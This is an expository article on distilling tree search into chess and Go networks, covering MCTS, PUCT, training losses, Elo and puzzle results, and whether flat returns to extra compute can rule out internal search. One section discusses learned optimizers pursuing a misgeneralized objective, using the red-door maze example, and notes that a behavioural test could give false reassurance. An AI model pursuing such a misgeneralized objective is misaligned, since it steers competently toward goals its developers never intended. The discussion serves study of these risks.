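# Search distilled into neural networks, and what flat returns to extra computation show

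## Search, learned policies and the test of adding computation

A chess program can choose a move by search, which means listing the available moves, following each through the replies and counter-replies, scoring the positions at the end, and playing the move that leads to the best of them. It can also feed the position to a neural network that outputs a move directly. The strongest programs have long relied on search, but over the past decade researchers have trained networks to reproduce the answers that a search arrives at. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes one that reaches grandmaster level in fast games against humans without running a search program. Such a network might still search within its own computation. One possible test is to give the system more computing time. A search program gets stronger, while the network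 plays the same move as before, but this difference alone does not show that no search takes place inside the network.

### A network, a tree and one chess position

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a short chess puzzle that can serve as an example throughout the definitions. White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. After Black's capture, White is a knight down, and the reason for the sacrifice appears only with the rook move.

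A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps. The input, here the placement of the pieces, is a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies and adds these numbers, with a simple non-linear step mixed in, to make a new list. Each later layer does the same to the list from the layer before, and the last layer produces the output. Training gradually adjusts the multipliers, or parameters, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied, from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. A forward pass goes through the same 15 layers whether the position is a dead draw or the puzzle above.

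A *policy network* outputs a probability for each possible move. For the puzzle, a good one puts most of the probability on knight to g6. A *value network* outputs the expected result of the game, which here should be close to a certain White win. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, shogi and Go, uses one network for both. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write it as $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $s$ is the position, $\theta$ the parameters, $\mathbf{p}$ the list of move probabilities and $v$ the expected result, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

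A tree search deals with many positions. It starts from the current one, the root, draws a branch for each move, and draws further branches from the positions at the ends. Chess trees grow far too fast to draw in full, so the program has to choose where to look. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) does this through repeated simulations. Each simulation walks down from the root, and at each position $s$ it takes the move $a$ with the highest score. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, use this one:

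$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}} + w\,\frac{\hat{\pi}(a|s)}{n(s,a)+1}$$

Here $n(s)$ counts the simulations that have passed through the position, $n(s,a)$ counts those that continued with move $a$, and $r(s,a)$ is the sum of their results. The left-hand term is the move's average result so far. The square root is larger for moves that have been tried less often in the simulations. The remaining term favors moves to which the policy network $\hat{\pi}$ gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the move gets more visits. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds the position, estimates its value (AlphaZero uses the network's $v$), and adds that value to the total for every move on the path. After the last simulation, the program plays the most visited move.

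Suppose that in the puzzle the policy network gives knight to g6 a probability of only two per cent, because the move loses a piece. The early simulations try other moves. Eventually the neglect term sends one to g6, later ones continue through the pawn capture to the rook move, and the resulting win is passed back up the tree. The sacrifice's average value rises, more simulations follow, and the program plays a move that its own network rated poorly. Search like this, run by a program outside the network, is *explicit search*. *Internal search* would be carried out by the network's own computations.

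### Plan, look-ahead and search

What counts as internal search depends on the definition, and the most careful definitions come from work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a *plan* as a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* a plan when two conditions hold. First, a simple model such as a logistic regression, called a *probe*, must be able to read the future actions from the network's activations (its internal numbers) with sufficient accuracy. Second, editing the activations so that the probe reads a different plan must change the network's actions. Without the second condition, a probe might pick up information that is present in the network but doesn't affect its choices.

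They define *search* as generating several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluating the predicted outcome of each, and selecting the plan with the highest value. *Look-ahead* is a weaker condition that requires using the consequences of future moves along at least one line of play.

In the chess puzzle, a network has a plan if a probe can read "knight to g6, then rook to h4" from it before the knight moves. It looks ahead if the future mate on h4 contributes to the high probability of the knight move. It searches only if it also computes an alternative line, such as a quiet retreat of the knight, and chooses the sacrifice because mate is better than the result of the retreat.

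A network can choose a chess sacrifice without looking ahead. After training on thousands of similar positions, it might give the move a high probability simply because the pieces are in a familiar arrangement. Its follow-up moves might even look like a plan, although the network had not worked out where they lead. Jenner and colleagues give knight forks as an example of a move that a network can choose from geometry alone. Another network might follow the sacrifice through to mate without comparing it with any alternative, which is look-ahead without search. Search in this sense always includes look-ahead.

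Two teams studying the same kind of Sokoban network agree that it plans but disagree about whether it searches, a difference that a loose use of "planning" would hide. Taufeeque and colleagues found a causally represented plan in their network but concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They had looked for a representation of how good each plan was and had not found one. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, read their evidence as suggesting a search that evaluates plans.

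### Training a network on the answers of a search

*Distillation* means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower system. To distill a search, researchers run it on many positions, record the answers, and adjust the network until a single forward pass gives nearly the same answers.

Anthony and colleagues did this for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones. They ran MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move on 100,000 positions and tried two kinds of training target. One was the move that the search had played. The other was the share of simulations that had gone through each move, which gives the training loss

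$$-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\,\log \pi(a|s)$$

where $\pi(a|s)$ is the network's probability for move $a$. If 9,000 of 10,000 simulations in the chess puzzle went through knight to g6, the target for that move would be 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 would go to the other moves in proportion to their visits. The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally well (each missed it on roughly 47% of positions), yet the one trained on shares was stronger by 50 Elo points, give or take 13. *Elo* is a rating computed from game results and comparable only within one pool of players; a lead of 100 points predicts about 64% of the points in a match. The share target probably helps because it penalises a confusion between two nearly equal moves only lightly and a blunder heavily.

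Three further batches of 100,000 positions added another 120 points. The final network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. That is too few games to say which was better, but they were clearly close. The network needed a single forward pass per move, compared with 10,000 simulations for the search.

AlphaZero turns the same step into a loop. The search plays games against itself, and training then minimises

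$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

so that $v$ approaches the game's actual result $z$, the move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ approach the search's visit shares $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the parameters stay small. The updated network guides the next round of search, whose answers become the next targets.

Computation used this way is *amortised*. The developers do it during training, and the learned function then produces each answer with little further computation. Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* contrasts this with direct optimisation, which works out each answer afresh. The training targets contain only the search's conclusions, not the tree that produced them, so the loss neither requires the network to rebuild the tree nor prevents it from doing so. Training keeps whatever arithmetic gives the right answers within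 the available layers.

### Three ways of adding computation

*Inference compute* is the computation used to produce an answer after training is over. *Flat returns* means that increasing it does not improve performance. Extra time does not help a policy network used on its own, because a second forward pass on the same position produces the same numbers as the first, and a faster chip only produces them sooner. A test that could show either flat or steep returns therefore has to vary something other than running time or chip speed.

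One way to add computation is to leave the network unchanged and have an outside search program run more simulations, applying the network to more positions. Returns are flat if the combined system plays no better with 1,000 simulations than with 100.

A recurrent network carries internal numbers, called its recurrent state, from one step to the next, so researchers can give it more computation by running extra steps. The Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues has three layers and runs them three times for every move. In an added *thinking step*, the network receives the same picture of the level again and updates its state without acting, so five thinking steps add 15 rounds through the layers. Returns are flat if the share of solved levels stays the same as steps are added. This network solves more levels with a few thinking steps, but the share falls slightly beyond 16, so a test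 that began at 16 would miss the gain. In language models, the text they write plays a role similar to the recurrent state, because each new token (a word or piece of a word) becomes input for the next. *LLM Complexity* (2026) therefore plots a model's accuracy against its token budget.

A trained network has a fixed number of layers, so adding more means training another network. Returns are flat if deeper networks, trained in the same way on the same data, play no better. This test compares different networks, and it is easy to confuse the effect of depth with that of a larger parameter count or longer training.

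One network can be flat on one of these and steep on another. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on text records of board games. For a given chess position it outputs the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. Ten times as long to produce that list would leave the list unchanged. With MCTS around the same network, playing strength climbs:

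| Simulations per move | Estimated chess Elo |
|---|---|
| none (network alone) | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

From 100 simulations upwards, each doubling adds about 50 rating points. The absolute ratings are rough, because Schultz and colleagues anchored them to a rating list for fast games, and their search-assisted players were too slow for those time limits. The upward slope does not depend on the anchor. The team then trained the network further on search trees written out as text. The resulting model writes a small tree of moves and values before it chooses a move, and it too gets stronger as the tree grows. Schultz and colleagues call this internal search. The network does compare lines in its own output, but it does so over many forward passes that build on the intermediate results already written, rather than within a single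 pass.

### From flat returns to "no search"

One argument for concluding that a system does not search is that it performs no better with more computation. A system that searches would improve, on this reasoning, because it could examine more lines or follow them further. The logic is valid, so the argument depends on whether a searching system would in fact improve, and on whether the tester added computation of a kind that the suspected search could have used.

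Published papers have made similar arguments. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, list good use of extra thinking time among the properties that a planning agent should show. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that "a system that takes constant time to produce the next token" cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Their example is a yes/no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. No procedure can answer every such question in a bounded time, yet a language model's one-word answer takes no longer for a hard case than for an easy one.

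That shows a single token cannot settle every case. It does not show what the forward pass does on the cases it gets right, and it does not apply to models that write at length before answering, which Kambhampati and colleagues set aside in a footnote and which have since become standard. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that on block-stacking problems, the number of thinking tokens Gemini 3.0 Pro uses grows in proportion to the complexity of the plan. The paper takes this as evidence of step-by-step computation, though it cannot rule out that the model is repeating a learned pattern.

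*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard definition used in AI safety. It calls a system an *optimizer* if the system internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure and is "not a property of its input-output behavior". A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the search for a good shape. The paper gives TreeQN, whose builders put a tree search inside the computation that produces its output, as an example of a network that would qualify. A curve of performance against compute describes input-output behaviour, so on this definition it can be at most indirect evidence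 that a network is an optimizer.

Whether flat returns to extra computation can rule out internal search matters for telling a passive tool from an agent. A network of stored heuristics repeats what worked in training, so its failures in new situations tend to look clumsy. A network that searches can find actions that nobody saw in training, and it will use them to pursue whatever objective it contains. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. If it learned to seek red things instead of doors, it would steer competently to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors. If flat returns could rule out internal search, developers could easily test for this danger without looking inside the network. Otherwise, the same test would give false reassurance. The link from search to agency is itself an assumption, and Hubinger and colleagues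 say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing an objective coherently.

They used chess as a test case. Most networks of the time, they argued, were probably collections of well-tuned heuristics, because developers spent far more computation on training a network than on running it. They thought this approach would not extend to chess. They wrote that a plain network that learned to play chess well would plausibly have to do something like a tree search internally, given reasonable limits on computation.

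## AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero played without tree search

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the same method, each combine a neural network with a tree search, and researchers can turn the search off. Because the network was trained to copy the search, its playing strength without it measures how much of a search's output one forward pass can reproduce, regardless of how the pass computes it.

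### How the search's results get into the weights

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the training loop that AlphaZero inherited from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's slightly earlier Go program. The network starts with random parameters, and the program plays games against itself. Before every move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which in AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations and took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation runs the network once, on the position it adds to the tree, and the network's move probabilities become the priors for the moves from that position. The program then turns the visit counts $N$ into probabilities $\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$, where a lower temperature $\tau$ puts more weight on the most visited move, and samples its move from them. At the end of the game it stores each position with its search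 probabilities and the game's result, and the network trains on these records.

The rule that steers the simulations is PUCT, a predictor-guided version of the upper-confidence score from the Hex experiments. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, write it out in full. At position $s$ the simulation takes the move $a$ with the highest

$$\frac{c\,\sqrt{N(s)}}{N(s,a)+1}\;P(s,a) \;+\; Q(s,a)$$

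Here $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ is its prior from the policy network, $c$ is a constant, $N(s,a)$ counts the visits to the move, and $N(s)$ is the total for all moves from the position. The Hex formula gave a rarely tried move a bonus whatever its prior, but PUCT multiplies the whole bonus by the prior, so a move with a prior close to zero gets almost no simulations. To guard against this, AlphaZero mixes random noise into the priors during training.

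The knight sacrifice from the first section shows how the rule behaves. Suppose White has three moves to consider, and the network gives a quiet rook move a prior of 0.6, a queen retreat 0.3 and the sacrifice 0.1. Let $c$ be 2, let an unvisited move have $Q = 0$, and let every simulation through the rook move return +0.1 and every simulation through the queen retreat −0.1. After nine simulations the scores are:

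| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook move | 0.6 | 7 | +0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Queen retreat | 0.3 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Knight sacrifice | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The tenth simulation therefore goes to the sacrifice, although it has the lowest prior. Suppose the network evaluates the resulting position at −0.4 because White is about to lose a knight. The sacrifice's score falls below zero, so the next forty or so simulations go to the other moves. The square root in the sacrifice's bonus keeps growing while its visit count stays at one, and at about the fiftieth simulation it has the highest score again. This second visit adds the position after Black's capture, which the network also evaluates at −0.4. The third visit, a little before the hundredth simulation, continues to the rook move on h4 and reaches checkmate, worth +1.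 If every later simulation through the sacrifice also ends in mate, the move has about 88% of the visits after 800 simulations.

The training target for this position is roughly 0.10 for the rook move, 0.02 for the queen retreat and 0.88 for the sacrifice. The policy's share of the loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$, which is 2.10 for the network's current probabilities and would be 0.42, its minimum, if they matched the target. The gradient of this loss with respect to each move's raw score, before the network converts the scores into probabilities, is $p_a - \pi_a$. Training therefore raises the sacrifice's score in proportion to 0.78, and lowers the rook move's in proportion to 0.50 and the queen retreat's in proportion to 0.28.

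A single update changes the probabilities only a little, but the same parameters serve every position, so the change carries over to others with similar features. If, after many updates, the network gives the sacrifice 0.5, the rook move 0.35 and the queen retreat 0.15, the same search reaches the mate on its eighth simulation instead of about its ninety-seventh. It can use the simulations it saves to explore lines it had no time for before. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" because its probabilities usually select stronger moves than the network's own, which gives the network something to learn in every round. The value output also learns from search, because its target is the result of a game in which both sides searched before every move.

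Each time, the network learns only part of what the search found. It must reproduce in one pass what took the search hundreds of passes on later positions, using parameters that must also fit millions of other positions. The network also learns some things late. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only well into its training. Ladders are capturing sequences that can run across the whole Go board, and human beginners learn them early.

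The search also takes up most of the computation. AlphaZero's training used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate self-play games and 64 second-generation chips to train the network on them.

### The same networks with the search switched off

Ruoss and colleagues entered three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero in a tournament, with 400 games between every pair of players. They also tested each version on 10,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was correct.

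| Player | Network passes per move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1 | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | about 30 | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | about 400 | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 1 | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | about 30 | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | about 400 | 2858 | 99.6% |

The policy-only player makes the move with the highest probability. The value-only player runs the network on the position after each legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. Ruoss and colleagues list both as playing without search, but the value-only player amounts to a small explicit search, because a program outside the network compares the outcomes of all the legal moves. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe such a player as emulating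 a search of depth one. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) puts the advantage of value-based play on puzzles at about 150 Elo, though it requires much more computation.

Only the two policy rows show what one pass through the network can do. Searching with 400 simulations adds 693 Elo points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela, so they would be expected to score about 98% and 96%, respectively, against their own networks without search. Leela's network alone is some 500 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero's. It is also level with the largest transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations (2299), although that model makes a pass for every legal move.

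Comparisons between the two networks need some care because they differ in size and training. Ruoss and colleagues warn that firm conclusions hold only within a family of models. They describe Leela's network, T82, as convolutional, but Miłosz and colleagues describe T82 as a transformer with the same width and depth and about 109 million parameters. That is also the size of the network in which Jenner and colleagues looked for evidence of look-ahead. Absolute ratings also depend on the pool of players. Monroe and Chalmers list AlphaZero's policy and value players at 1620 and 1853, figures they took from Ruoss and colleagues' paper, evidently in an earlier version. Both are about 150 points lower than in the table, but the gap between them is nearly the same.

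The gap between the raw network and the full program is far wider in Go. After 40 days of training and 29 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero's raw network had an Elo rating of 3,055 and the full program 5,185. The raw network was close to AlphaGo Fan (3,144), the program that beat the European champion in 2015 with a tree search running on 176 graphics processors. The gap is smaller in chess partly because frequent draws between strong players compress Elo ratings. AlphaGo Zero also had five seconds per move in the Go comparison, over twelve times as long as its searches in training.

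The policy-only rows are the only ones in the table where returns to computation are flat. Running the network again on the same position would give the same output, so spending an hour per move would not raise the ratings of 1777 and 2292. If a player instead drew its moves at random from the network's probabilities, repeated draws could differ, but a majority vote over many draws would converge on the move with the highest probability.

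The steep gains from row to row come from the program around the network, which does the averaging and comparing. The network computes the same function in every row, so the 566 points that Leela gains reflect the network and the search program together. The same applies to rating curves over thinking time. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did, but AlphaZero examines 80,000 positions a second, or nearly five million in a minute. A network that compared lines of play internally would repeat its answer just as a network that matched patterns would, and an outside search could improve either of them.

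### Stronger networks in a single pass

Bare networks have become much stronger since AlphaZero, mostly through changes in architecture. AlphaZero and the early Leela networks were convolutional, so each layer updated a square using only that square and its neighbors. Information from a1 needed at least seven layers to reach h8, although a bishop covers the distance in one move. Leela's newer networks are transformers, in which each square can draw on any other square within a single layer, using weights computed for each position. Another module adjusts those weights to reflect how pieces move, so that squares a knight's move apart count as close. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* compares the policy-only strength of these transformers with that of T78, the project's best convolutional network. The first transformer, BT1, was 13 Elo stronger than T78 in August 2022, and BT4 was 270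 Elo stronger in February 2024. BT4 has slightly fewer parameters than T78 (191 million against 195 million) and needs about 40% less arithmetic per position.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, give the fullest account of this design and of how they trained its largest version, Leela-CF. They trained it on a fixed set of games instead of running the self-play loop. An earlier Leela network of about 100 million parameters had played these games against itself with 600 search nodes per move, and the new network learned to predict the visit shares and the results. It became stronger than the network that had generated its games. In early experiments, games produced by a convolutional network and by a transformer worked almost equally well, which suggests that the strength of the searching player matters much more than the kind of network inside it.

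In Monroe and colleagues' tournament, Leela-CF's policy is rated 2374 and solves 93.5% of the same 10,000 puzzles, while a value-only player built on it is rated 2466 and solves 97.2%. A convolutional Leela network of similar size is rated 2096 on policy and 2168 on value. Monroe and colleagues fixed the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer at its published 2299, so ratings from the two tournaments are roughly comparable. By these ratings, a modern Leela network that looks one move ahead through an outside program is about as strong as AlphaZero's network with 400 simulations.

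The better network also strengthens the full engine, though by less. With search, the transformer version of Leela beat the convolutional version by 105 to 112 Elo in matches of 2,000 games, at budgets that gave the convolutional version about 160,000 to 640,000 simulations per game. When both play from the policy alone, the gap is 278 Elo. The comparison is loose, since the ratings come from different pools and stronger players draw more often, but it fits the idea that search was already providing part of the better network's advantage. Versions of Leela with these transformers later beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

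The BT4 file that most recent studies use matches Leela-CF in every dimension that Monroe and colleagues report and has the same puzzle score. Two teams have measured how well it finds forced mates in a single pass per move. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, sampled 20,000 Lichess puzzles for each length up to mate in four and 5,000 for mate in five. Miłosz and colleagues used the same puzzles up to mate in four and, for mate in five, every Lichess puzzle whose forced mate is exactly that long. They accepted any move that keeps the forced mate, so the two columns also differ in scoring.

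| Forced mate in | Solved, Lin and colleagues | Solved, Miłosz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 89.0% | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 70.7% | 58.0% |

Longer mates give BT4 more moves to get wrong, but that explains only part of the decline. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, so dividing the rate for each length by the rate for mates one move shorter roughly estimates how often BT4 finds the first move. In Miłosz and colleagues' column, that is about 99% for mate in two, 94% for mate in three, 83% for mate in four and 75% for mate in five. Later moves are harder to foresee from the starting position, and BT4 has the same 15 layers for all of them. The decline is consistent with a network that follows lines internally and runs out of layers, but equally consistent with one trained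 on fewer examples of long combinations.

BT4 does not always rank mate in one first. In a position that Lin and colleagues analyse, it gives 28.8% to queen takes h7, which is checkmate, and 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7. A program that tried each legal move and checked for mate would always find the mate.

### Training BT4 to play without a search

The ratings of BT4's policy understate what its architecture can do in one pass if copying a search is a poor way to learn to play without one. Miłosz and colleagues argue that it is, for two reasons. First, the visit counts are only an approximate guide to which move wins most often for a player that cannot search. The knight sacrifice, for instance, is a good move only for a player that will also find the rook move after it. Second, the network trains on positions from games played with search, but it reaches different positions when it plays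 without search.

Miłosz and colleagues therefore continued BT4's training for about 2,000 steps on games that it played against itself, with one pass per move and no tree search. After each move $a$ they compared the value network's estimate of the position before and after it,

$$A = \bigl(1 - v(s')\bigr) - v(s)$$

where $v$ is the expected score between 0 and 1 for the side to move, and $1 - v(s')$ turns the opponent's expected score in the new position $s'$ back into the mover's. A positive $A$ means that the move turned out better than expected, and training then raises its probability. Without a restraint this process feeds on itself, since a move whose probability has sunk to nothing never gets another trial. In a run without any restraint, the network ended up playing a single opening line 99.9% of the time.

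The restraint that Miłosz and colleagues propose is a penalty for drifting from the original BT4,

$$\beta \sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a|s)}{\pi_\theta(a|s)}$$

in which $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original policy, $\pi_\theta$ the one in training and $\beta$ a weight. The penalty becomes very large if the new policy drops a move that the original considered promising, and it hardly matters for moves that the original had already dismissed. BT4 learned its probabilities from visit counts, so they still list the moves that a search would have looked at, and the penalty keeps those moves in play while the results of the games reorder them.

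The version with this penalty solved 81.4% of the mate-in-four puzzles, up from 77.2%. The table compares its other results with those of a control that Miłosz and colleagues trained for the same number of steps directly on solutions to Lichess puzzles, excluding the puzzles used in the tests. The rating changes come from games played without search.

| Version of BT4 | 100,000 puzzles | 20,000 puzzles rated 2400 or higher | Rating change |
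|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 93.9% | 60.0% | |
| Self-play with the penalty | 94.9% | 62.7% | +12 (±8) |
| Training on puzzle solutions | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 (±9) |

The gain in playing strength is small. The best-rated version with the penalty, which differed only in how it sampled moves during self-play, came out 17 points ahead of the original and won 361 games against it, drew 318 and lost 321. Miłosz and colleagues caution that part of this margin is luck, because this version was the highest-rated of many configurations.

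The control gained about three times as much on puzzles as any self-play version, but it lost 730 of its 1,000 games against the original. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the losses to training on positions from outside the network's own games. A puzzle position always contains a winning tactic and most game positions do not, so a network that learns only from puzzles probably learns to try tactics when it should not. In a milder case from the 2024 tournament, Leela's value-only player solved slightly more puzzles than AlphaZero with 400 simulations but finished 52 points below it. Success on tactical puzzles is therefore a weak guide to how well a network plays whole games.

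Miłosz and colleagues also examined the original BT4's errors. Their 100,000 puzzles required 231,739 moves, of which BT4 missed 6,840. In 71% of those failures, the correct move was the network's second choice. The extra training corrected 29% of these second-choice cases, but only 11% of the cases where the correct move ranked third and about 5% where it ranked fourth or fifth. It corrected none of the 186 cases where the move ranked sixth or lower, and none of the 390 where BT4 had given it a probability below 0.05. Self-play without search can reorder the moves the network ranks highest, but it rarely tries the rest. A tree search can reach them because PUCT increases a neglected move's bonus with every simulation that goes elsewhere.

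## A transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations

AlphaZero and Leela learned from searches guided by their own networks, but Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an outside teacher, Stockfish 16, an engine that combines a fast tree search with a small evaluation network. They had it score billions of chess moves and trained an ordinary transformer to predict the scores. The first version of their paper, from February 2024, was titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. Critics soon questioned the word "grandmaster". The program scores every legal move, so whether it plays without search depends on whether that counts as search.

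### From a search to 15 billion labels

The team extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people played on Lichess in February 2023. Stockfish then spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, holds 15.3 billion labelled moves and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce.

Stockfish gives its estimates in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted a score of $c$ centipawns into a win percentage with Lichess's own formula,

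$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

so an advantage of one pawn becomes 59% and an advantage of three pawns becomes 75%. For a forced mate Stockfish gives the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and the team recorded all such cases as 100%. They then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 percentage points wide. A move worth 59% falls into the 76th bin, and the network learns to predict that bin.

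The network outputs a probability for every bin, much as a language model outputs one for every possible next word. The training target puts most of the weight on the correct bin and some on its neighbors, so the loss is smaller for predicting a nearby bin than a distant one. The largest network has 16 layers and 270 million parameters. It trained for 2.67 passes over the dataset, with no sign of overfitting.

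### About 30 passes for each move

The network's input is a text description of the position followed by one candidate move. From the output, a program computes the move's expected win percentage,

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{128} z_i\, P_\theta(z_i \mid s,a)$$

where $z_i$ is the win percentage that bin $i$ stands for and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the network gives it. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, one pass scores knight to g6, another scores a quiet knight retreat, and so on through the list of legal moves. The program plays the move with the highest score. Positions have about 30 legal moves on average, so a turn takes about 30 passes. For the largest network this took 57 milliseconds on one of Google's AI chips, while the Stockfish procedure that made the labels takes about 1.5 seconds per position.

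Ruoss and colleagues describe the player as using no explicit search. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, classify the same method as a depth-one search. Miłosz and colleagues call a close relative a "one-ply value lookup" (a ply is one player's move). Like Leela's value-only player, this one runs a small explicit search that never follows the opponent's replies. If later moves affect a score, they do so inside the forward pass that produces it.

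That pass also does some work that a search program would normally do. Leela's value-only player gives its network the position after each move, while this network receives the position before the move and the move's name, so it has to account for the move's effect itself. The network still depends on the program for the list of legal moves, because Stockfish never labelled an illegal one. When Ruoss and colleagues chose the highest-scoring of all 1,968 move names, the move was legal in only 0.5% of test positions.

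Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to output Stockfish's best move in one pass. With labels from the same million games, these were 492 Elo points weaker than the networks that score moves, which had about 30 times as many training examples. With 40 million examples each, the gap shrank to 252 points. Part of the remaining gap probably arises because a label that names only the best move leaves out what Stockfish found about the others. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on the teacher's full distribution over moves would largely close the gap. Leela's policy network is consistent with this, since it learned from a full distribution and matches their largest transformer with a single pass per move.

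### Results

| Player | Tournament Elo | Lichess, mostly against bots | Lichess, against humans | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 2054 | | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2259 | 2156 | | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms for each legal move | 2711 | 2713 | | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s for the whole position | 2935 | 2940 | | 100% |

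The two Lichess columns give blitz ratings, from games in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Ruoss and colleagues set the tournament scale so that the largest transformer's rating equals its Lichess rating against bots, which is why 2299 appears twice.

The fourth row is the Stockfish setting that produced the labels. It is 412 Elo points ahead of the largest transformer, so the transformer would be expected to score about 9% of the points in a match against it. The last two rows use about the same amount of time per position, but the labelling setting divides that time equally among all legal moves, good and bad, and plays 224 Elo points weaker as a result.

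The Lichess player also used two aids outside the network. Every forced mate falls into the top bin, so the network's values don't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and in a won position it may switch from one winning plan to another without finishing the game. When the five best moves all scored above 99%, the program therefore used Stockfish to confirm this and then played Stockfish's choice among them. The input also contains almost no game history, so the program checked whether a move would repeat a position for the third time and, if so, set the move's value to 50%, that of a draw. The program used Stockfish only when the game was nearly won, so this help does not explain how the transformer reached such positions, but it probably saved some wins.

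Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the gap of almost 600 points between the ratings against humans and against bots. They suggest that humans resign lost games while bots play on and sometimes escape, that the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not share a scale, and that bots punish tactical mistakes more severely. The team recruited players of National Master level and above to study the games, and these players found that most of the losses to bots could be explained by a single tactical blunder.

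One of the games against humans shows what such a mistake looks like. Playing Black, the network captured a knight on b4 with a rook and scored its own position as better, while Stockfish scored White's as better. White took the rook, Black took back with a knight, and White then won that knight with a queen check that also attacked it. By Black's very next move after the capture, the network's scores agreed with Stockfish's. A program that followed the captures for six half-moves would have found the problem before giving up the rook. (Black won the game anyway.)

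### What memorisation could explain

Opening moves repeat from game to game, but with about 30 legal moves per turn, two games rarely share a position after the opening. Ruoss and colleagues tested their networks on 1,000 games from March 2023, a different month from the training games. The training data contained 14.7% of the positions in these games, mostly from the first few moves. Only 1.33% of the 10,000 test puzzles started from a position in the training data.

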